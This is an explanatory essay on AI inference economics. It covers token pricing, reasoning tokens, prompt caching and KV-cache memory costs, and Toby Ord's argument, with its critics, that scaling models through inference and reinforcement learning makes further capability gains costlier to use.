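# Does the cost of running AI models slow frontier progress?

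## What an answer from an AI model costs

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Each run uses computing power, so a model keeps costing money for as long as people ask it questions. Developers of language models (programs that read and write text) used to improve their products mainly by training bigger ones. In late 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a model called o1 that scored better the longer it worked on a question. Researchers use the term inference scaling for improving a model's results by letting it use more computation on each task. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a growing source of AI progress. It also makes each answer more expensive, and researchers disagree about whether that expense will slow progress.

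Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks the cost of running AI models will be a real constraint. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expects that improving models' abilities through inference will limit both how widely companies can serve a model and how many people can afford it. The research organisation Epoch AI disagrees about how long this constraint will last. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants that the cost can be large at first, but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast that the burden soon shrinks. The two positions are partly about different quantities, so definitions matter more than usual here.

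### Tokens and prices

Models read and write text in units called tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of 75 English words per 100 tokens. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

Developers who sell access to their models charge by the token and usually post the price per million tokens. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, any attached documents, standing instructions and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more because the model has to produce them one after another. Anthropic, which develops Claude, charges five times as much per output token as per input token for every Claude model in its *Pricing*. In OpenAI's *Pricing*, the ratio for the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models ranges from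 five to eight for prompts of ordinary length.

The cost of a task is then simple arithmetic:

cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at a given date). If someone pastes in a 1,500-word letter, or 2,000 tokens, and gets back a 500-token reply, the input costs 1.6 cents and the output 2 cents, for a total of 3.6 cents.

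If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies, those tokens are billed as output and add 80 cents. The total comes to about 84 cents, 23 times the earlier figure, even though the price per token is unchanged and the visible reply may be the same length as before.

### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

The extra 20,000 are reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. Customers mostly cannot read them. OpenAI hides them, bills them as output, and says a model usually generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Google offers customers a summary of the reasoning but charges for all the reasoning tokens. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens in a usage count that comes with the answer.

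One way a customer can limit the cost of an answer is to set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task. OpenAI lets customers cap everything the model generates, but warns that if the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no answer. The company suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

The other way is an effort setting, a coarse control over how much the model writes. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", and Anthropic offers five. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On a low setting, a Claude model will still reason about a hard enough problem, but less than on a high setting. The same setting can therefore cost very different amounts on two tasks, and the buyer learns the cost only afterwards. Anthropic also tells customers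 that on Fable 5.2 the top setting costs more than the one below it, often for only a small gain.

People who use these models through a monthly subscription never see a price per token. Anthropic tells its subscribers that higher effort makes them reach their plan's usage limits sooner. Subscribers who choose it therefore get fewer answers for the same fee.

### Paying to reread a conversation

The formula needs one correction for long jobs. A model has no record of a conversation between requests unless the provider's system supplies one, so the customer's software typically resends the whole history at each turn, and all of it counts as input again. This matters little in a short chat but a great deal for an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results.

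Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store text the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without caching, the company's coding agent would reprocess the full history on every turn. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for fresh input, $10 per million to store text for five minutes, and 20 cents per million to read it back.

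Suppose an agent takes 50 steps in quick succession, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the start and 50,000 at the end, which adds up to 1.275 million over the whole job. At the full input price that comes to $10.20. With caching, storing the new text costs 50 cents and rereading the old text about 25 cents, so the input bill is roughly 75 cents. An estimate that ignored caching would overstate this part of the bill almost fourteenfold. (Caching gives no discount on output, so newly written reasoning tokens still cost the full $40 per million.)

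A careful measurement of cost per task therefore extends the formula above by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by that kind's price and adding the results. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of a test task this way in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, counting fresh input, cache writes, cache reads, reasoning tokens and answer tokens.

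Even a single model's price per token can vary. Anthropic halves the price for work that can wait and doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for customers who want faster output. Large customers may negotiate discounts. The list price can also be well above or below what the provider spends on computing. A price may fall because computing got cheaper or because of a competitor's launch.

### Training cost and inference cost

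A developer pays to train a model before any customer uses it, and can spread that cost over all later use. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. If it gives 10 billion answers over its life, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. If it gives 100 billion, training adds one cent. Suppose each answer also costs 84 cents in inference, treating the list price as the true cost for simplicity. The total cost per answer is then 94 cents at 10 billion answers and 85 cents at 100 billion. More answers can't bring the total below 84 cents, because each one still incurs the inference cost.

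Ord compares the older economics of language models to those of software, which has a large upfront cost and a comparatively low cost for each extra customer. Heavy inference weakens the comparison because a developer can't spread the cost of inference over more users, since more users require more inference. Epoch AI accepts this part of the argument.

A developer pays the training cost once per model, but developers replace their models often, so each model has only a limited time to earn that cost back. Training also includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, and every attempt means running the model. Ord separates this inference during training from inference at deployment, when a customer is waiting for the result. For the question of who pays and how often, inference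 during training counts as a training cost. In the dispute between Ord and Epoch AI, "inference cost" means the cost at deployment.

### Three quantities that move separately

People who say AI is getting cheaper or more expensive may mean the price per token, the cost per task with the newest model, or the fixed-capability cost. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, on a given date, of reaching a set level of performance with any model.

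An invented year shows how far apart these can drift. In January the newest model solves half the tasks in some programming test, writing 20,000 output tokens on each. In December its successor, at the same list price, solves seven tenths of them and writes 60,000 tokens on each. By then there is also a smaller model on sale at $10 per million output tokens, which solves half the tasks with 16,000 tokens apiece. Leaving input aside, the figures are:

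| Quantity | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens, newest model | $40 | $40 |
| Cost per task, newest model | $0.80 | $2.40 |
| Fixed-capability cost (solving half the tasks) | $0.80 | $0.16 |

The change in what an AI model's answer costs depends on how it is measured. List prices have stayed the same. A firm that always buys the newest model now pays three times as much per task, while a firm satisfied with January's results can get them for a fifth of what they cost then.

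The fixed-capability cost can be measured only once some model has the capability. In January no model could solve as many as 70% of the tasks, so that level of performance had no price. A rapid fall in the cost of old abilities helps anyone willing to wait, but it doesn't show how much the next ability will cost when it first appears.

Cost per task can rise for two very different reasons. A model may cost more to run on the same tasks, as in the table, or customers may have started giving it longer ones. The figure also depends on whether one counts attempts or successes. In the invented year, the newest model's cost per attempt triples, while its cost per solved task roughly doubles, from $1.60 to about $3.43.

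Price per token can mislead buyers even when they compare two models sold at the same time. OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per million tokens may not lower the total cost. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a coding test in which Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price per token and on its top effort setting, averaged $12.82 per task, while Fable 5.2 on a lower setting averaged $6.72 for nearly the same score. Anthropic tells users that this can happen, for example, when a stronger model finishes in one pass but a weaker one needs rounds of clarification and revision.

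### What "slowing progress" could mean

"Progress" is also ambiguous. It could mean how quickly the most capable model improves, whether or not the public can use it. The natural way to measure this is by test scores over time, letting models use as many tokens as help them. A high running cost does little to slow this kind of progress directly, because a developer needs to run a model only a modest number of times to find out what it can do. But it can slow progress indirectly, because if customers will not pay for expensive answers, the developer has less to spend on the next model.

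Progress could also mean public releases, in which case a slowdown would show up as fewer or later launches. Release dates are easy to collect, but the reasons behind them can be hard to determine. Franzen reports that Google first gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cybersecurity defenders, and that Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Companies can restrict access for reasons unrelated to the cost of serving a model, so a gap between releases is not by itself evidence that inference costs caused it. It is also unclear whether a model counts as released when only some people can use it.

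Frontier progress could also mean the spread of AI into ordinary use, which running costs affect most directly. Ord gives the example of a developer with a fixed stock of chips. If a new model gets its ability from 100 times as much inference per task, then on its first day those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that did not need the extra inference. Evidence for or against this kind of slowdown would come from usage, spending and how much work people hand over to the models, and very little would come from test scores.

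AI capabilities can advance well ahead of their use. Ord considers a period in which the first AI systems to match human workers cost more to run than the workers' wages. Policymakers could watch a demonstration and safety researchers could study the systems, while most employers carried on as before. The high cost would delay the systems' use but not their development. Ord also describes the opposite case, in which developers put their extra inference into training. The best models might then improve faster while people outside the companies knew less about them, and a lack of notable releases would be poor evidence that progress had slowed.

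Any claim that progress is slower needs a baseline, which could be last year's pace or the pace we would have seen if inference were cheap. A trend line can show whether progress has slowed since last year, but not whether it would have been faster with cheap inference, because progress might speed up for other reasons while the cost of running the models still holds it back.

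## How longer reasoning raises the cost of serving a model

When a server reads a prompt, it passes all the tokens through the model in parallel, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding, because each new token depends on the one before. At each decoding step, the server has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory again.

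Fetching data from memory takes much longer than calculating with it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, generating text for a single user. The chip does about one arithmetic operation for each byte it fetches, but it could do 295 in the same time, so more than 99% of its calculating power goes unused.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives rough times for reading prompts and writing answers. It models a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download). Suppose 500 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. By Epoch AI's formulas, the rack needs about half a second to read all the prompts and 1.1 seconds to write all the answers. Since there are eight times as many input tokens as output tokens, each output token takes roughly 18 times as much of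 the rack's time as each input token. Providers can narrow this gap by using idle processors to read the next prompts while the rack is still writing the current answers.

### Sharing the weights

A simple formula approximates the time a server needs for one decoding step, in which every user gets one new token:

time per step = (weight bytes + number of users × KV bytes per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

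Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can fetch per second. The KV cache ("KV") holds data about every earlier token in a conversation. Each user has a separate KV cache, but the weights are the same for everyone, so the server can fetch them once per step and use them for all its users. This is called batching.

In Epoch AI's example, the weights take up 500 GB and the rack can fetch 576 TB per second, so fetching the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each user with about 8,500 tokens of history adds half a microsecond. A step therefore takes 0.92 milliseconds with 100 users and 1.27 milliseconds with 800. Serving 800 users instead of 100 produces eight times as many tokens in 38% more time, which cuts the cost per token by 83%.

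Batching stops helping once the processors are fully busy, and beyond that point extra users make everyone wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 users for prompts of 8,000 tokens. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 130 users, because the computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### The size of the KV cache

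A language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer the new token draws information from the earlier ones. The server therefore stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to work out how relevant that token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. Most models store several such pairs per layer, one for each "key-value head".

The arithmetic is easy to do for Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta with a simple design. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

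2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The server stores about a third of a megabyte for every token, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up 10.5 GB. If a server has 500 GB free after loading the weights, it can hold about 1,500 users with 1,000 tokens each, but only 47 users with 32,000 tokens each. The expense of fetching the weights is then split among 47 users instead of 1,500.

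*Gossamer* (2026) points out that with long reasoning, the caches leave room for fewer users and the server must fetch more data for each user at every step. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) measured the effect on a small scale, with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a single 24 GB graphics card. When the answers grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the number the card could write at once fell from four to two. Its total output at the longer length was only about 40 tokens per second.

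Large data centres often run out of memory bandwidth before they run out of memory capacity. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, notes that an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole 80 GB memory. If a provider wants to give each user more than about 41 tokens per second, the chip has less time per token than it needs to read its whole memory, so more capacity would not help. Long caches still raise the cost of serving in this case, because reading them takes time.

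Singh calculates the length of conversation at which a server spends as much time fetching caches as fetching weights. For Llama 3 70B, that length falls from 53,400 tokens with 8 users sharing the weights to 13,400 with 32 and 1,700 with 256. A busy server running this model would pass that length early in almost any long piece of reasoning, and would then spend more time fetching caches than weights.

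### Why later tokens cost more than earlier ones

The cache grows as the model reasons, so each token costs a little more to write than the last. Kimi K2.6 has a much more compact cache than Llama 3 70B, at about 35 kB per token in Epoch AI's setup. Suppose 500 users share its weights, so that each user's share of the 500 GB comes to 1 GB per token written. One of them sends a 2,000-token prompt. The data the server must fetch for that user depends on how long the model reasons:

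| Tokens written | Average length of history | Data fetched per token | Data fetched in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,250 tokens | 1.08 GB | 0.54 TB |
| 20,000 | 12,000 tokens | 1.42 GB | 28 TB |
| 100,000 | 52,000 tokens | 2.82 GB | 282 TB |

Increasing the number of tokens 40-fold, from 500 to 20,000, increases the amount of data 53-fold. A 200-fold increase, from 500 to 100,000 tokens, increases the data more than 500-fold.

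In general, if the prompt has *p* tokens and the model writes *n*, then

data fetched = *n* × (weight bytes ÷ users) + cache bytes per token × (*pn* + *n*²/2)

Doubling *n* doubles the first term and can nearly quadruple the second, because the *n*² part dominates when answers are long. The table holds the number of users at 500. If longer answers force the provider to serve fewer users at once, each user's share of the weights also rises.

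Customers mostly don't see this in the price, because providers usually charge the same for the first output token as for the hundred-thousandth. OpenAI makes an exception for very long prompts. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI charges twice the normal input rate and one and a half times the normal output rate for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Where the price is flat, revenue from short requests may be covering part of the cost of long ones.

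Epoch AI also estimated how much text the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion output tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, so making prompts 16 times as long cut output to a fortieth. This probably overstates the drop for agents, because the estimate assumes that servers process each request from scratch and so spend a lot of time reading long prompts. A provider that had stored an agent's history could skip most of that work.

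### How well the arithmetic fits real servers

The times above assume that the hardware runs at its advertised speed, which it does not. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, and found that they overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average. The formulas fitted reasonably well after Epoch AI made three corrections: it assumed that servers reach 30% of the advertised bandwidth and 65% of the advertised calculating speed, and it added 5 milliseconds of delay per step. (It chose those numbers to fit the same runs, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.)

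This kind of cost model is therefore better for estimating how costs change with text length or the number of users than for estimating the cost in dollars. It is even less useful for Claude or GPT models, because their designs are secret. Outsiders don't know how large the weights are, how much cache each token needs, how many users share a server or what the company pays for its chips. Without those figures, they can't calculate a provider's costs or profit margin.

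### Parallel attempts and agents

A model can also use more computation by attempting the same problem several times and keeping the best answer. This puts less load on the server than one long attempt with the same total number of tokens, because each attempt's history stays shorter. In the Kimi example, one attempt of 80,000 tokens requires fetching about 198 TB of data, while eight attempts of 10,000 tokens require about 100 TB in total. The server can also read the prompt once and keep one copy of its cache for all eight attempts, and the user waits less because the attempts run at the same time. A customer who pays by the token still pays the same amount for the output. Whether eight short attempts are as likely to succeed as one long one depends on the task.

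Agents put more load on the server because their histories keep growing. According to NVIDIA, they carry instructions, code, logs, documents, command results and their own earlier reasoning from step to step. With prompt caching, the server doesn't have to process all of this again. But it still has to read the cache for the whole history each time it generates a token, unless the model's design lets it skip some.

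The provider also has to store the cache while the agent waits for a command to finish. Keeping it in the chip's fast memory leaves less room for other users. Moving it to the server's ordinary memory frees that room, but by Singh's figures the connection to that memory is about 50 times slower than the H100's own memory. A 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B has a 42 GB cache, which would take about two thirds of a second to bring back. That's a small delay for an agent that has just spent five minutes running tests, but it would be far too slow to repeat for every token.

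Some providers charge for this storage. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $10 to store a million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra for 30 minutes, and $20 for 12 hours. Charging only twice as much for 24 times as long would make sense if OpenAI moved idle caches to cheaper memory, but OpenAI does not explain in the price list how it stores them.

### Paying for speed

A provider can make a model write faster by putting fewer users in each batch. Each step then takes less time, but fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. The provider can also split the model across more chips, so that each chip has less data to fetch. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and with enough chips these exchanges add more time than the split saves. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B can't exceed 189 tokens per second on H100s, however much the provider spends. The best compromise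 in that model is a setup that writes 107 tokens per second for each of 136 users, at 27 cents per million tokens.

Developers now sell this choice directly. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for the doubled price. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode, and sells an even faster one called Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate, and OpenAI plans to raise that to six times in March 2027. Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI takes 30% off background work that it may finish within two hours and 40% off if it has eight hours, and it also has a half-price tier. At the end of 2026, output from GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore cost from $20 to $120 per million tokens.

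Switching to a faster mode in the middle of a long job can be expensive. Anthropic keeps separate caches for its two speeds, so a customer who turns on fast mode pays the full input price for the conversation so far. For 200,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, that is $3.20, compared with 4 cents to read the same history from the standard cache.

These prices are only a loose guide to what speed costs the provider. The mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed Claude Opus 4.7 at six times its standard price but the next model, Opus 4.8, at only twice, and the standard price had not changed, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to serve the model quickly, or decided to accept less profit. The reason for Fable 5.2's pricing is similarly unclear. According to Franzen, it writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic cut the price by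 20%. A provider can't both increase speed and cut the price that way by changing the batch size alone.

### What makes each token cheaper

A mixture-of-experts design can reduce the cost of fetching and using the weights. Such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token, so it needs roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all.

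The saving on memory is smaller, because different users need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a server with one user fetches 3% of the experts at each step. With 32 users it fetches 64%, and with 100 users it fetches 96%. Even so, in Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, costs $1.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is also larger and, in these setups, generates tokens almost twice as fast.

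Developers have shrunk the KV cache even more. The V4 models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, which reduces the number of entries by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. The vLLM project, which makes open-source software for running models, calculates that a million-token conversation needs 9.62 GiB (10.3 GB) of cache with V4, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like DeepSeek's earlier V3.2. Storing the cached numbers less precisely roughly halves the V4 figure.

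Before that last step, V4 needs about 10 kB per token, while Llama 3 70B needs 328 kB. If the cache shrinks in proportion for shorter conversations, the 500 GB that could hold the caches of 47 Llama users at 32,000 tokens each could hold those of about 1,600 V4 users. That is slightly more than the number of Llama users it could hold at 1,000 tokens each, so V4's better design makes up for a 32-fold increase in length.

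V4 also uses sparse attention, so a new token draws on only some of the earlier ones. After a million tokens, the layers with the lighter compression have about 250,000 entries each, and the model picks the 512 most relevant. With these changes combined, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache at that length, according to DeepSeek's own figures, which SemiAnalysis cites.

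Providers can shrink an existing model's cache by deleting part of it. *ReasonAlloc* kept only 1,024 tokens' worth of cache in its graphics-card test, and total output at 16,000 tokens rose from 40 to 219 tokens per second. However, the server may delete something the model later needs. Choosing what to delete also takes work, which can outweigh the savings on a busy server. *KARA* (2026) tested a method called SnapKV with up to 128 requests at once. The server wrote more answers at the same time, but its total output fell by an average of 11% at the largest batch size.

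Lower precision, meaning fewer bits per number, helps most when a server spends most of its time reading the cache. Singh calculates that storing Llama 3 70B's cache with 2 bits per number instead of 16 would make a server with 32 users run 4.8 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. With one user, it would run only 1.25 times as fast, because it would still spend most of its time fetching weights. These are theoretical upper limits, and answers tend to get worse below 4 bits.

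Another technique, speculative decoding, produces several tokens per fetch. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple the speed of decoding. The whole job runs only 1.6 to 2 times faster, because guessing ahead doesn't speed up reading the prompt. Erdil found that one provider was serving Llama 3 70B faster, for its price, than his theoretical model allowed without a technique like this. Outsiders can sometimes use such comparisons to infer which techniques a company must be using, but not to calculate its costs.

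Newer chips have more memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200 can fetch 8 TB per second, 2.4 times as much as the H100. But newer chips also cost more to rent, which offsets part of the gain. Erdil compared three earlier generations of NVIDIA chips at their rental prices and found that each new one ran Llama 3 70B only about 25% faster for the same cost per token.

Combining these techniques speeds up a server by less than the product of their separate gains. In one of Singh's examples, with a single user and 512,000 tokens, lower precision makes the server 1.91 times as fast, and deleting half the cache makes it 1.37 times as fast. Together they make it 2.05 times as fast, rather than about 2.6 times, because the server still has to fetch the weights. A developer can also use the savings for longer reasoning instead of cheaper answers. A model that needs a tenth as much cache per token can reason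 over a history ten times as long before each new token costs as much as it used to.

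## The argument that each gain in capability costs more to use

Long reasoning makes an answer more expensive to produce. Toby Ord argues that it has also become the main way to make models better, so further gains in ability will raise the cost of using them. His essays since January 2025 add up to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Test scores rise with the logarithm of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model), so equal gains need ever larger increases in compute.
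2. Recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning (RL) that taught models to make good use of longer outputs.
3. RL itself scales poorly, so developers can't keep getting these gains from training alone.
4. Inference costs recur on every use, so a developer can't recover them by finding more users.
5. Therefore, adding compute will lift AI progress less than it has since 2020.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Ord thinks progress from scaling up pre-training then stalled, perhaps because developers ran short of good text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he cited GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but soon announced plans to retire. He acknowledged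 that some people found the model impressive.

### Turning points into costs

Over the range where the logarithmic rule holds,

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of percentage points a model gains from each tenfold increase in compute. To gain *k* more points, a developer has to multiply the compute by 10^(*k*/*b*).

Ord estimates *b* from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. They show the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as OpenAI increased either the RL compute or the inference compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the two lines as follows (the last three rows are calculated from his readings):

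| | Inference | RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after 100 times more compute | 20% to 80% | 33% to 66% |
| Points per tenfold increase (*b*) | 30 | 16.5 |
| Compute needed for 10 more points | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| Compute needed for 60 more points | 100 times | 4,300 times |

Ord's own figure for the last cell is 10,000. He treats the RL line as exactly half as steep as the inference line, which makes *b* 15 instead of 16.5. This small change more than doubles the answer because *b* is in the exponent.

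His rounding is easier to defend if the lines are parts of S-curves, as he presumes. A score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line must bend eventually. On a simple S-curve running from 0% to 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount. Going from 20% to 80% improves the odds 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, while going from a third to two thirds improves them fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1. If a fourfold improvement takes 100 times as much RL, a 16-fold improvement takes 100 × 100, or 10,000 times as much.

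Ord checks the figure against another OpenAI chart, in which o1 and then o3 climbed from about 26% to 88% on a version of AIME over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. These are the increases in RL compute that each chart implies for a climb from 20% to 80%:

| Chart | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 together | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

All four figures are far above the 100 times that inference needs, so Ord's comparison doesn't depend on the rounding.

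A straight line on these charts is less impressive than it looks. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord explains that each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so costs too large for an ordinary chart still fit on the page. He also notes that researchers got similar lines by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The shape of o1's line therefore can't show whether its reasoning was better than repeated attempts, although Ord guesses that it was.

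Developers still treat log-linear gains as a success. Microsoft AI (2026) says it optimised the RL system behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of training steps.

Logarithmic returns alone don't slow progress. If a score rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer who triples compute every year gains about 14 points a year until the score nears its ceiling. If compute grows by only 50% a year, the gain falls to about 5 points. Ord therefore has to explain why compute can't keep growing at the old rate, and his explanation is the recurring cost of inference.

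### How much of the gain comes from longer outputs

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate two effects of RL. A trained model may do better with the same number of tokens, which adds nothing to the cost of each use, and it may also learn to make use of more tokens, which raises that cost. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 model that he assumes Anthropic built it from.

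Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different output lengths. He extended it down to the number of tokens the older model used to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with that many tokens. He attributed the gap between that estimate and the older model's actual score to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
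|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, whose data Ord used, had credited about half of the improvement to RL alone. They measured RL's contribution with Sonnet 3.7's reasoning switched off, but its output was still about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from extra tokens.

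Ord's percentages come from a single pair of models and depend on the output length at which he measures the effect of RL. He uses the older model's short output length. The older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. If so, RL would account for most of the improvement in a comparison at the longer length. The percentages are best read as the share of the gain that users must pay for again on every task. They don't show how much of the gain would have happened without RL, and Ord says that RL made the longer reasoning useful.

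Epoch AI largely accepts this account, but adds that RL lets models do tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of inference, and that many of these tasks take more steps. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses the second point to object to Ord's case. If a new model writes ten times as much because it is doing a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's pay hasn't changed. Redwood Research would reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost. By that definition, a rising number of tokens per task is not enough to support Ord's case, because the tasks may be growing too.

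Developers can also train models to write less. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta penalised its Muse Spark model for using too many reasoning tokens during RL, a method Meta calls thought compression. RL therefore doesn't have to keep lengthening a model's answers, although such a penalty may reduce accuracy on problems that need long reasoning.

### How well RL scales

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain questioned Ord's estimate of the RL slope. Denain wrote that Ord had read it off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. Scaling trends also often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

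The slope depends only on ratios of compute, so it can be estimated without the missing figures. OpenAI later released a version of the o1 charts that marks relative amounts of compute, though the absolute amounts are still secret. This version confirms that both charts cover a factor of 100. The small number of data points is a more serious problem. If Ord's readings of the RL line were three percentage points too high at one end and three too low at the other, the straight-line figure of 4,300 would become either 1,200 or 28,000, depending on which end was too high.

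Denain also argues that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little need to use it efficiently. He cites Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who compared several RL methods on a model with 8 billion weights. They fitted each method's results to an S-curve:

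score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^*B*)

The midpoint is the amount of compute that yields half the possible gain, and a larger *B* makes the curve steeper. The paper's own combination of methods, ScaleRL, reached a ceiling of 61%. Denain reads its slope as more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used method.

A steeper slope would help far more than an ordinary efficiency gain. If a developer finds a way to reach every score with a tenth of the compute, the next ten points still take four times as much compute as the last ten. If the slope doubles, the required increase in compute falls to its square root, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold. RL would then scale as well as inference does in his charts, and a developer would pay for it only once.

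It isn't clear that leading developers have achieved anything like this. Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI, and they tested the model on held-out maths problems from the same collection as its training problems. Their largest run took 100,000 hours of chip time, and they accurately predicted its second half from its first. This suggests that S-curves can be reliable for at least a doubling of compute.

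Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions over a similar range. They trained one model on maths and another on maths and code, fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. A straight line on the logarithmic scale predicted the maths model's later scores fairly well. The model trained on both levelled off on several tests, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for maths. The logarithmic rule may therefore overstate the gains from RL, whereas Denain's point about better methods suggests that Ord's slope understates them.

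Ord also uses OpenAI's later models to estimate how much additional RL helps. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. That would mean a developer can pay once for more training and cut the cost of reaching a given score by about two thirds on every use. But OpenAI may have improved o3 in other ways too, in which case the extra RL accounts for only part of the saving.

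Ord calls such an exchange "a great deal" while RL is a small part of training. DeepSeek, for example, spent only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as it had on pre-training. The exchange gets worse as RL's share grows. If pre-training takes one unit of compute, successive tenfold increases in RL have these effects:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
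| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. From there, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies almost the whole training cost.

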